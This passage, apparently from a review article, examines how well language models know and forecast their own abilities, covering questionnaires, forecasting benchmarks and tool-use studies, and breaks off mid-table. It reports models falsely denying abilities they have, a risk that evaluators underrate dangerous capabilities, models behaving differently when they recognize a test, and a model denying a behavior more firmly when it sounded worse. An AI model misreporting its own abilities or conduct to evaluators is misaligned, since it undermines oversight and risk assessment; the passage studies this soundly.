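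Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from outside evidence, such as training text about past leading models, than from its own behavior. Developers put models through millions of practice episodes on very hard tasks, yet the models seem to have no memory of what this implied about their skill. The explanation fits the finding that models underestimate themselves, since past models were weaker. It also fits the similarity of their estimates, because models trained on the same text would form the same picture of themselves whatever their skill.

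The experiment did not test this explanation, and at least one other is possible. If developers train every model in a family to sound modest, the models will also give low and similar estimates. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could train copies of one model on different accounts of what AI can do, give every copy the same training in tone, and see whether their estimates differ.

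### Ten statements about confidence

Psychologists measure people's general confidence with the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a set of ten statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), so totals run from 10 to 40. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to ten models with no task beforehand, and again after three math questions, three common-sense questions and three texts to summarize. The statements were the same each time and never mentioned the task just finished, so even the later totals are general self-descriptions.

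| Model | No task | After math | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

The models' self-rating totals don't seem to measure skill, since all ten models answered every math and common-sense question correctly, whatever their total. Qwen3-30B gave itself the lowest possible rating before any task and 30 after the math questions. The much smaller Qwen3-4B went from 29 to 19 after getting the same questions right. When Jackson and colleagues repeated each session three times, 95% of the individual ratings were identical, so these changes were not random fluctuations.

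Still, the study is only weak evidence that self-ratings don't track performance. When every model gets a few easy questions right, there is no difference in performance for the ratings to track. The models' performance differed only on the summaries. Most errors there involved a medical note, but Grok 4, which rated itself highest, also missed details in at least one of the other texts.

The models' explanations suggest that the totals measure how developers trained the models to talk about themselves. Asked about solving problems by trying hard, Qwen3-30B rejected the idea that "effort" applies to it at all, while GPT-5 took effort to mean working through a problem with enough context. All ten models gave low ratings to a statement about getting one's way against opposition, for a combined rating of 11 or 12 when the minimum was 10. These low ratings are very weak evidence of how competent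 the models are.

For the same reason, the models' average of 23.58, against a human average of 29.55, does not show that they underrate their abilities. Jackson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to statements that presuppose human effort and coping, which some models are trained to disclaim. When asked whether they were sure, the models that revised their totals lowered them by an average of 1.3 points, and Gemma 3 27B's total fell from 21 to 10 after three such questions. These changes may reflect deference to the user rather than a better estimate.

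### A cat, a bomb and a search

A questionnaire can only suggest that a model underrates its abilities. Anthropic's 2025 post *Won't vs. Can't*, which covers models that are now old, gives examples of a model denying an ability it had. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether, morality aside, it could draw a certain thing in ASCII art, using only text characters. The prompt added that the model didn't have to draw anything, because the user only wanted to know whether it was "physically" able to.

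Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat, a mango and a person skiing. When asked about a bomb, death and tear gas, it said it could not create images of any kind. It also said it could draw a cute puppy with its tongue out but not a demonic half-starved zombie puppy.

Anthropic selected these examples. In about three quarters of the pairs it tried, the model claimed an ability for a pleasant subject but denied it for an unpleasant one, and no pair showed the reverse. The post shows five of these split pairs. If both directions were equally likely, all five would go the predicted way only once in 32 times, so the pattern is probably real, although the post does not give the total number of pairs. The model's answers were inconsistent even on pleasant subjects. Asked about two friends, it said it could generate ASCII art, then said in the next sentence that it could not generate images in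 any way. Anthropic suggests that the word "physically" may have made the model unsure enough of its abilities for the subject to change its answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar pattern with the verb "search". When asked to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the top repositories for "delicious fish", it produced a list, but it said it couldn't search GitHub for "rotten fish". It did the same with robins singing and robins fighting. The model had no internet access, so the denials were true, and it must have recalled or invented the lists. The unpleasantness of the subjects may not fully explain the denials. Claude also declined to search for "magic potions that will make you stronger" after listing repositories about nutritional supplements. Potions aren't a particularly distasteful subject, but there are few obvious repositories about them to remember.

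The post's last example is an anecdote about an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Other instances had been browsing Wikipedia for hours, but a new instance, asked to find photos of the researcher on the web, said it could not access the internet. When the researcher asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it clicked on the text editor beside the Firefox icon.

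Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often or why Claude models do this, and offers its comparisons with human behavior only as illustration. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the pattern for ASCII art.

Newer models rarely claim inability when they refuse harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the responses. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's policy and only 1% claimed inability. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

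The 1% is a rough figure. GPT-5.5 agreed with human coders about the reason in 72 of 77 refusals, so its errors could outnumber the refusals in this category. A bare "I can't assist with that" would presumably count as giving no reason, so models may use the language of inability more often than the figure suggests. The prompts asked for something harmful, whereas Anthropic asked Claude 3 Sonnet only whether it was able to do something. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, from the same generation, already moralized strongly when it refused. How a model refuses harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to how it answers questions about its abilities.

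### Why a model might deny an ability it has

ChatGPT's answer about images is the clearest case of a model giving an outdated description of itself. A specification can correct such an error when the missing fact concerns the set-up. If it states that the model will receive an image, the model doesn't have to guess from what earlier models could accept. Errors about skill are harder to correct, because a model given an hour and a terminal still has to estimate how well it will use them. The models in Variengien's study hardly changed their estimates even after they had the chance to test themselves. Naming a task does at least let a model estimate its performance on that task instead of its general ability.

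Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a puppy but not a zombie puppy. The two drawings need much the same skill, so an outdated self-image can't explain the difference. Instead, the model tends to avoid some subjects and says "I can't" when it is reluctant. More detail about the task won't remove this tendency, and Anthropic's prompt had already set morality aside. But a specification makes the tendency easier to detect, because the auditor can change only the subject and hold every other condition fixed.

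Reluctance matters most when the ability is dangerous, because a model that denies having the ability could lead evaluators to underestimate the risk. Anthropic notes that evaluators get more faithful results from versions of a model without harmlessness training. This is only a partial remedy, since even those versions often behave differently when they recognize a test.

An ambiguous verb is the easiest cause to remove. "Search GitHub" can mean sending a query to the site or listing repositories from memory, and each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers fits one of these meanings. If the auditor writes "list five repositories you remember, without using the internet", lacking a connection is no longer a valid reason for the model to decline. The list may still be wrong, so someone has to check that the repositories exist. Ambiguity alone also doesn't explain why the model chose the narrow meaning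 for rotten fish and the broad one for delicious fish. The model must also have some reason to prefer one meaning, such as reluctance or a lack of repositories to recall.

An auditor can tell these causes apart by varying the wording and the subject independently. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the auditor would ask about the cat and the bomb in the original words, then ask whether it could print a ten-line drawing of each using only keyboard characters. If it said yes to both precise questions, the original denial depended on the vague wording. If it still said no to the bomb alone, reluctance would be the more likely cause. If it said no to both, it would probably be mistaken about its own skill. Anthropic published answers only to the original wording, so its examples can't show whether reluctance was enough to cause the denial or whether the vague wording was also necessary.

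## How forecasts change when the model sees the task

Seeing the task may improve a model's forecast even if the model knows nothing about itself. It can recognize the task as one that AI systems usually fail and give a low probability that happens to fit its own case. To distinguish this from self-knowledge, an experimenter has to separately vary how much the model learns about the task and whether the question is about that model or AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar varied both, so their study is the best evidence on what a specification adds.

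### Varying the information and the subject

Each of their nine evaluations measures how often a model does something under a range of conditions. Capability, the one that measures ability, uses the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The model answers 20 questions in each subject, and its share of correct answers is the rate it has to predict. The other eight measure conduct, such as how often a model lies under pressure or breaks an airline's rules for changing bookings.

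Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six labs, for twelve entries. Six of the models are small or mid-size and have one entry each. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each ran twice, once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning.

At the lowest level of information, a model reads only a description of the situation and estimates how many times out of 100 it would act in a certain way or answer correctly. At the next level, it also sees its own measured rates under other conditions. At the highest level, it sees the exact evaluation questions and gives a forecast for each, and the average of these is its forecast for the condition. In the generic-subject control, Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". A model that draws on knowledge of itself should predict its own results better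 when asked about itself.

The score for a model's forecasts was their correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the forecasts, so a model that overstated its accuracy by 20 points in every subject would still score 1. A model that gave the same forecast in every condition scored 0.

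Even perfect forecasts would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates depend partly on luck. A model that knows 80% of a subject will usually answer between 14 and 18 of 20 questions correctly, depending on which questions come up. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, the highest correlation that perfect forecasts could reach. They dropped the cases in which noise outweighed real differences between conditions. They also chose their prompts on one set of conditions and scored the forecasts on another, which left 23 subjects for Capability.

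### What the extra information was worth

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Its own past results, asked about itself | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Exact items, asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Exact items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
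| Exact items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When the models saw only a description, their forecasts were almost unrelated to what they later did. Seeing the exact items helped on average, and on Capability it raised the correlation to +0.43, the highest for self-prediction from exact items on any of the nine evaluations. But the generic question worked as well. Across all evaluations, asking about the model itself changed the correlation by −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage of asking that way is probably very small.

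Giving the models a record of their past results also improved their forecasts on average, though hardly at all on Capability. The models had no advantage in interpreting their own records. Given the same records, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' remaining results better than they did (+0.28 against +0.19).

The +0.62 from other models' answers is an average over many forecasters, and averaging cancels individual errors. A fairer comparison with self-prediction is to score one model's forecasts against the results of one other model. On Capability, this gives +0.40, against +0.43 for a model's forecasts of its own results. The last row uses only other models' scores in each subject, not forecasts. An auditor who knows those scores can predict a new model's strong and weak subjects far better than the model can.

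### Why only 4% of the variation is the model's own

The high figure in the last row comes from how alike the models are. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation between conditions is specific to one model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r equals c, the other models' results predict everything that is predictable, and the specific share is zero. On Capability the share was about 0.04, which, with a correlation of 0.83, implies a noise ceiling just under 0.85.

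The models mostly find the same subjects hard. If nearly all of them do better in geography than in abstract algebra, a model could forecast this pattern for itself equally well from self-knowledge or from general knowledge of AI. Even a model that knew its own strengths perfectly could hardly beat the average of the others. The lack of a clear self-advantage on Capability is therefore weak evidence that models don't know their own abilities. The test of the airline's rules gives stronger evidence, because about 97% of the reliable variation there was specific to the model, yet forecasts from the exact items reached only +0.11. However, those items showed only the opening of a long conversation, so the models had to guess how the rest would go.

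The 4% figure describes only the pattern across subjects, so it also doesn't mean that the models are nearly equal in ability. One model could be 15 points better than another in every subject without changing the figure, and that is the difference most buyers care about. The figure also doesn't apply to agents, because it comes from exam questions and one particular set of models.

Programming tasks may divide models more. When Barkan and colleagues compared results on 1,140 Python problems, all the models they had tested by then solved the same 271 and failed the same 193. The other 676 problems, 59% of the total, had mixed results, so a forecast that was right for one model would have been wrong for another. Some of this variation must come from stronger models solving more problems overall, and some from chance on a single attempt.

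### Forecasts on programming tasks

Those 1,140 problems come from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming tasks. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on each problem in a single attempt. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned about a costly mistake. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail.

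In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable model, and discrimination seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend. Claude's apparent rise in discrimination started from a low level, since most Claude models discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the experiment cannot show whether the trend has continued.

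Suvarna and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 with longer command-line tasks. They used two benchmarks, TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. Each model gave five forecasts per task, which the researchers averaged, and then made up to 32 attempts at the task. Many attempts give a much better estimate of the true chance of success than the single attempt per task in the Python experiment. Each forecast in this table is the success rate plus the reported gap.

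| Model | Benchmark | Success | Mean forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

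All three models forecast too high, but their forecasts closely followed the change in difficulty. From TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 23 points and its mean forecast by 21. GLM-5.2's fell by 11 and 9 points, and Qwen3.5-9B's by 20 and 17. If an auditor had measured each model's overconfidence on TBLite and subtracted it from the forecasts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the mean forecast would have been off by two or three points. That correction would fix the average but would not make the forecasts better at separating the tasks a model completes from those it fails, and it might not hold for a different kind of work.

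The forecasts were much worse at reflecting differences between models. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The training raised the success rate on TBLite by 13 points, but the trained model's mean forecast was 3 points lower than the original's.

### Too low in general, too high on the task

These results can be consistent with Variengien's finding that recent models underestimate their score on a general index of capabilities, because a model can do that and still overestimate its chance of fixing a given bug. The models also differed, since Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, while the programming studies used older or smaller ones, apart from GLM-5.2.

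Either difference could explain the conflict. Blandfort and Pawar's figures for Capability show that changing the question alone can produce such a conflict, since the models, subjects and percentage scale stay the same. The table gives the mean forecast minus the measured accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| From a description | −8 | −15 |
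| With the exact questions | +7 | +5 |

The models were underconfident when asked about a subject in general but overconfident when asked about the questions in it. Forecasts for AI agents in general shifted even further in the same direction, so the models' modesty about themselves can't be the main reason for the low figures in the first row.

One possible reason is that a model given only a description relies on what it has read about AI, much of which concerns weaker systems. When it sees the question, it may instead find an answer that looks right and have no easy way to tell that it is wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation. Blandfort and Pawar also made this comparison after seeing the test results, and they give no margin of error for Capability alone. Still, the reversal means that an auditor shouldn't correct a model's forecasts by the amount it underrates itself in general,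 because the correction could be in the wrong direction.

### Choices instead of stated confidence

The percentage a model states may reflect how developers trained it to talk rather than anything that guides its actions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring what models do instead of asking them for percentages. In its delegation game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the team's number of correct answers. The prompt includes the teammate's record on earlier questions. A model with a sense of its own limits should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

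Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions without a teammate, so he could compare its choices with its earlier results. The questions were scientific or factual, some multiple-choice and others short-answer. He also controlled for visible features of the questions, such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between choosing to answer a question and having got it right before was at most 0.3. Many models showed some effect, but few showed it on all four sets.

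Part of the weakness comes from the measure, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. For some models, Ackerman could measure uncertainty more directly, by how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers. The correlation between this uncertainty and delegating reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models' choices therefore reflect their uncertainty, but that uncertainty only moderately predicts whether they are right.

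The models also relied on misleading clues about when to delegate, which made up nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation. Several models, for example, delegated more of the factual questions that called for a number, although they did better than average on those. In the game, a team gains from delegation if it scores higher than its better member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better.

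The game doesn't collect percentage forecasts, so it can't show whether a model's choices are better or worse evidence than its forecasts. Barkan and colleagues collected both when they offered models paid contracts, and nearly all the choices fitted a simple cutoff on the stated probability. But each model wrote its probability before its decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the stated number. Asking for the two in separate sessions would be a better test.

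*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people and reports that even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and by 50.6% on self-awareness. The self-awareness gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability. The comparison left out two of the four self-awareness tasks because they did not suit people. On a third, recognizing one's own writing, the researchers set the human score at 100% after a pilot test. The fourth asks whether the participant knows how to solve a problem, but only after they have attempted it, so the answer isn't a forecast. Its scoring also rewards pessimism on hard questions, because a model that gets 10% of them right and always answers "no" scores 90%.

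### Why a specification helps

The gain on Capability, from +0.06 to +0.43, could have at least three explanations. The exact questions make clear what the model is forecasting, show how hard the task is, and might let the model use some knowledge of its own skill.

Ambiguity also affects how people rate themselves. In 1989, David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg published *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, a set of experiments on why most people rate themselves above average. Participants did so mainly on traits that can mean many things, such as being sophisticated, and much less on narrow ones, such as being neat. A vague trait lets each person choose a definition that suits them. Participants' ratings fell when they had to use a list of criteria someone else had written, but did not change when they wrote down their own criteria beforehand.

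From a description, the models rated their own accuracy 7 points above that of AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference shrank to 2 points, but their estimates of their own accuracy rose by about 15 points, from too low to too high. A specification works like the list written by someone else in the 1989 experiments, so it should deflate a model's claims. That parallel holds only for how the models compared themselves with others, because people in those experiments started out flattering themselves, whereas the models started out too pessimistic about AI as a whole.

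Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether ambiguity in the ordinary description of the evaluation explains why forecasts match results better when models see the questions. They gave six smaller models a full account of how the evaluation works but none of its questions. On Capability, the correlation between forecasts and results was +0.09 with the ordinary description, +0.17 with the procedure explained and +0.32 with the questions. On these figures, about a third of the gain came from explaining the measurement more clearly and the rest from showing the questions.

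On several evaluations of conduct, explaining the test more clearly made the models' forecasts worse. One of these evaluations offers extra points for an answer that the model believes is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would choose such answers 75% of the time, but it predicted 0% once the prompt explained what the test counted. The models seem to have denied the behavior more firmly as the wording made it sound worse. Answering a question correctly doesn't sound bad, which may be why the explanation improved forecasts on Capability. There was little ambiguity to remove there, however, because it is already clear what counts as a correct answer on a multiple-choice test. A task like "Repair this software" is much more ambiguous, so clarity could account for a larger share of the gain for agents.

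Information about difficulty explains most of the pattern on Capability. Seeing the questions improved forecasts about AI agents in general as much as forecasts about the model itself, and each model's forecasts fitted other models' results nearly as well as its own. All three models also lowered their forecasts when the terminal tasks became harder, which fits this explanation.

The generic-subject control is imperfect, though, because a model can judge how hard a question is by trying to answer it, and several of the entries could reason before replying. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the smaller models to predict how another named model would do on the MMLU questions, the predictions correlated +0.21 with the named model's results and +0.28 with the predicting model's own. Apparently some models used their own attempts even when asked about another model. A generic forecast could therefore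 contain information about the forecaster, so a tie between the generic and self forecasts would not rule out self-knowledge. These correlations come from the conditions that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose their prompts, and a similar self-advantage in their study nearly vanished on held-out conditions.

The results on Capability can be explained without assuming that models know their own skill, but only 4% of the variation was specific to each model, so the evaluation could hardly have detected such knowledge. The programming tasks leave more room to detect it, but neither Barkan and colleagues nor Suvarna and colleagues asked about AI agents in general or scored one model's forecasts against another's results. The second check would need no new runs. If GLM-5.2's forecasts predicted Qwen3.5-9B's results as well as Qwen3.5-9B's own forecasts did, there would be no evidence that Qwen3.5-9B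 can predict anything about itself beyond which tasks are hard.

Suvarna and colleagues published two example tasks, and the forecasts fit both models well on only one of them. On that task, which involves MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. On the other task, described earlier, both models forecast 88% but only GLM-5.2 ever succeeded. Two hand-picked tasks can't show which case is more common.

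### Whether training improves self-prediction

Training can improve self-prediction, but so far the gains have been narrow. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* used reinforcement learning on questions such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's reply. This improved self-prediction overall in three families of open models, and some of the improvement transferred to kinds of question not used in training. However, tests across models gave no clear sign that training had given the models special access to their own workings. Accurate forecasts would be useful to an auditor either way, but a forecast that rests on general knowledge may fail for a model with unusual strengths.

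Blandfort and Pawar found that learning to predict one reply doesn't teach a model how it tends to behave. When they trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict details of its next reply, such as the second word, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its forecasts from a description rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Training on the model's own measured rates improved some forecasts of those rates but brought no consistent gain on Capability. This training also changed the model's behavior, so part of what the model had learned was out of date by the end.

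*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trained two small models without using measured results. The models invented tasks and judged eight times whether each was feasible for them, and the reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. A model therefore earned the full reward for giving the same judgment all eight times, even if it was wrong. On a test of whether a model's later judgments match its earlier ones, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. The paper reports this gain of about 9 points as 28% because it divides by the starting score. Both models also improved on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the training did more than make them consistent. But many of those questions are impossible for anyone to answer, and recognizing them is a different skill from knowing which solvable tasks one will fail.

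## Stating the tools, the context and the time allowed

An exam question contains most of what a model needs to judge its difficulty, but the difficulty of an agent's task also depends on which tools the agent has, what it can read and how long it may work. To find out what stating one of these conditions does, an auditor needs the agent's forecast and its success rate, both with and without the condition. Suppose a browser raises an agent's forecast from 60% to 85% but its success rate only from 50% to 55%. The browser helps, but the forecast rises five times as much as the success rate.

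Experiments on these conditions usually measure only some of the four numbers. Many vary the conditions of the attempt without collecting the model's forecast, so they show how much a condition affects the result but not whether the model's forecasts account for it.

### What it means to have a tool

"The agent has a browser" can mean that the harness contains one, that the model's context describes it, that the harness will carry out requests to use it, or that the agent gets better results with it. Each of these can be true without the next, so a specification should list each tool, what it can reach and whether the agent's own prompt mentions it.

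Models sometimes claim to have tools that the harness doesn't provide. The Claude Help Center's *Claude is producing links that don’t work*, a support page from March 2026, warns that Claude can "hallucinate its capabilities" and claim to have sent emails or produced documents when it has no tool for either, but gives no rate. The early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite error when it denied having internet access despite having a working browser. A written list of tools gives the model the correct information in both cases, although neither example shows how well such a list works.

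A tool can also be present but forbidden. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran coding agents in OpenHands, which includes a browser, but switched the browser off. The bugs came from public projects, so an agent that could browse might have found the published repair. Describing the setup as "OpenHands with its standard tools" would therefore be too vague for anyone trying to repeat the test.

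A model may not use a tool even when it is allowed to. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, GPT-5 often submitted badly formatted files although it could have turned them into images and looked at them. When a longer prompt told it to do this, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The share of comparisons in which professionals preferred its work to a human expert's rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to state its confidence, but only on the last line of its finished answer, so this was not a forecast.

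### Search, code and confidence

A tool may make a model more or less confident depending on what the tool returns. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with a tool offered in the prompt, and with a tool it had been trained to use through reinforcement learning. The search questions came from two sets of factual questions, NQ and HotpotQA, and the code questions came from mathematics tests.

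The model stated its confidence with each answer. Xuan and colleagues averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that they compared the same errors each time. The last column below is that average minus the accuracy, a rough estimate of overconfidence in percentage points.

| Test | Set-up | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong | Rough overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
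| NQ | No tool | 15.5% | 87.9% | 72 |
| NQ | Search, prompted | 34.3% | 90.1% | 56 |
| NQ | Search, trained | 43.1% | 94.8% | 52 |
| HotpotQA | No tool | 18.7% | 85.9% | 67 |
| HotpotQA | Search, prompted | 22.4% | 91.1% | 69 |
| HotpotQA | Search, trained | 27.4% | 96.7% | 69 |
| AIME 2024 | No tool | 12.2% | 96.8% | 85 |
| AIME 2024 | Code, prompted | 4.4% | 91.5% | 87 |
| AIME 2024 | Code, trained | 18.2% | 86.8% | 69 |
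| MATH-500 | No tool | 63.4% | 97.1% | 34 |
| MATH-500 | Code, prompted | 48.6% | 91.3% | 43 |
| MATH-500 | Code, trained | 77.0% | 89.0% | 12 |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search tools cause severe overconfidence and that code interpreters reduce it. This holds for the model's confidence in its wrong answers, which rose with search and fell with code. But an audit measures overconfidence as the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it also depends on how often the model succeeds. On NQ, search raised accuracy far more than confidence, so the gap probably shrank. When a prompt merely offered the code interpreter, confidence fell but accuracy fell further, so the gap probably grew. Only the trained model seems to have improved on both measures with code.

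These estimates are rough because they treat confidence in shared errors as confidence in general. For the trained search agents, the estimates are within about a point of the calibration errors that Xuan and colleagues report.

The proposed explanation is that the two tools give different feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message, which gives the model evidence of the mistake. A search nearly always returns passages, often ones that share words with the query, whether or not they answer the question. The model may then treat finding text as evidence that its answer is correct. Code gives only partial protection, since a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

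The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. The search agents answered factual questions, the code agents did mathematics, and the two were trained differently, so the subject or the training could explain some of the contrast. Without tools, the model was already about 97% confident in its wrong mathematical answers, which left little room for an increase. A better test would keep the questions the same and change the feedback, for example by hiding the interpreter's error messages or having the search tool return a message when it finds nothing relevant.

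The model gave its confidence after using the tool, so these results don't show whether merely mentioning a search tool would raise a forecast made before the work began. Xuan and colleagues suspect that agents overrate themselves simply because tools are available, but their experiment doesn't test this.

They also tried to train the overconfidence away, and found that a better claim can come at the expense of the attempt. One reward for the search agent was

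reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Under this rule, a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, exactly as much as a correct answer given with zero confidence. On NQ the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Another reward, which always pays more for a correct answer than for a wrong one, kept accuracy at 45.5% and brought the calibration error down only to 0.30. An auditor who saw only the calibration figures would prefer the agent that answers half as many questions correctly.

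### Needing a tool and calling it

A calculator doesn't help an agent that does hard sums without it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They defined the need for a tool separately for each model, by having it answer each question ten times without tools. A model needed the tool for a question if it got any of the ten answers wrong. The researchers then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

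In one study, four small models from the Qwen and Llama families had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Their choices about whether to use the tool did not match their measured need for it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

These totals combine needless calculator use, which wastes a little time, with failure to use a calculator when needed, which risks a wrong answer. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the problems and failed to call it when needed on only 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B had the reverse problem, skipping a calculator it needed on 39.0%. Never using the calculator would have cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.7% to about 14%, but it would have been a bad policy because the model would have skipped the calculator on every problem that required it.

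The labels also depend on the cutoff. A model that gets a sum right nine times in ten is still labeled as needing the calculator. When the number of runs rose from ten to fifteen, the share of arithmetic problems labeled this way rose from 32.0% to 34.7%. The mismatch rates count calls and don't measure how many answers the tool would have corrected.

In a further test, Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether a tool was necessary before it answered a question. They did not ask for a forecast of success. The models' replies agreed only weakly with their measured need for the tool. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic and no higher than 0.19 on the factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B replied that a tool was unnecessary for every factual question.

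Asking the question also changed what the models did next. Depending on the model and the test, between 18% and 49% of decisions about whether to call a tool differed from those in runs without the question. Once a model has written "no", it tends to stick to that answer. An auditor should therefore ask for the forecast and run the attempt in separate sessions, because otherwise the question can alter the performance it is meant to predict.

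A model's internal activations indicate whether it needs a tool more accurately than its replies do. Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read this need from the activations, then used it to force or block tool calls on new problems. Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. They call this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" may be too strong, because long sums look hard to any reader and the classifier could be detecting that. The classifier worked less well on factual questions, where the wording gives few clues to the difficulty. Still, the result means that a model's failure to call a tool isn't good evidence that it lacks the information to decide whether it needs one.

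### What the agent can read

To document the context, the auditor should save the exact text the agent receives and list the files it can open. The record should also include any hints and say whether the agent can ask questions, who answers them, and what that person knows.

Shorter instructions generally lead to worse work. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts for their professional tasks to an average of 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Since the cuts included formatting requirements, some of the decline may come from wrong guesses about what the client wanted. The researchers didn't ask GPT-5 to forecast its performance on either version, so the results can't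 show whether its forecast would have dropped too.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison using 500 reported software bugs. In the full version, the agent got the original report and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden version, it got only a vague summary by GPT-4o, which was told to leave out what a programmer would need. In the interactive version, it got the same summary and had to question a user, simulated by GPT-4o, who had the full report.

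All six models repaired the most bugs with the full report, fewer with the summary and the chance to ask questions, and the fewest with the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The comparison is a little uneven because the simulated user also knew which files needed changes and would name them if asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired 60% of the bugs for which it obtained file locations and 38% of the others, but it obtained locations for only 9% of the bugs, and those may have been easier.

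In practice, agents aren't forced to ask questions, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues also gave the models a random mixture of full reports and summaries and let them decide whether to ask the user anything. A model was correct if it asked questions when given a summary or went ahead without asking when given a full report, so always asking or never asking would score 50%. The prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged questions.

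| Model | Neutral prompt | Some encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
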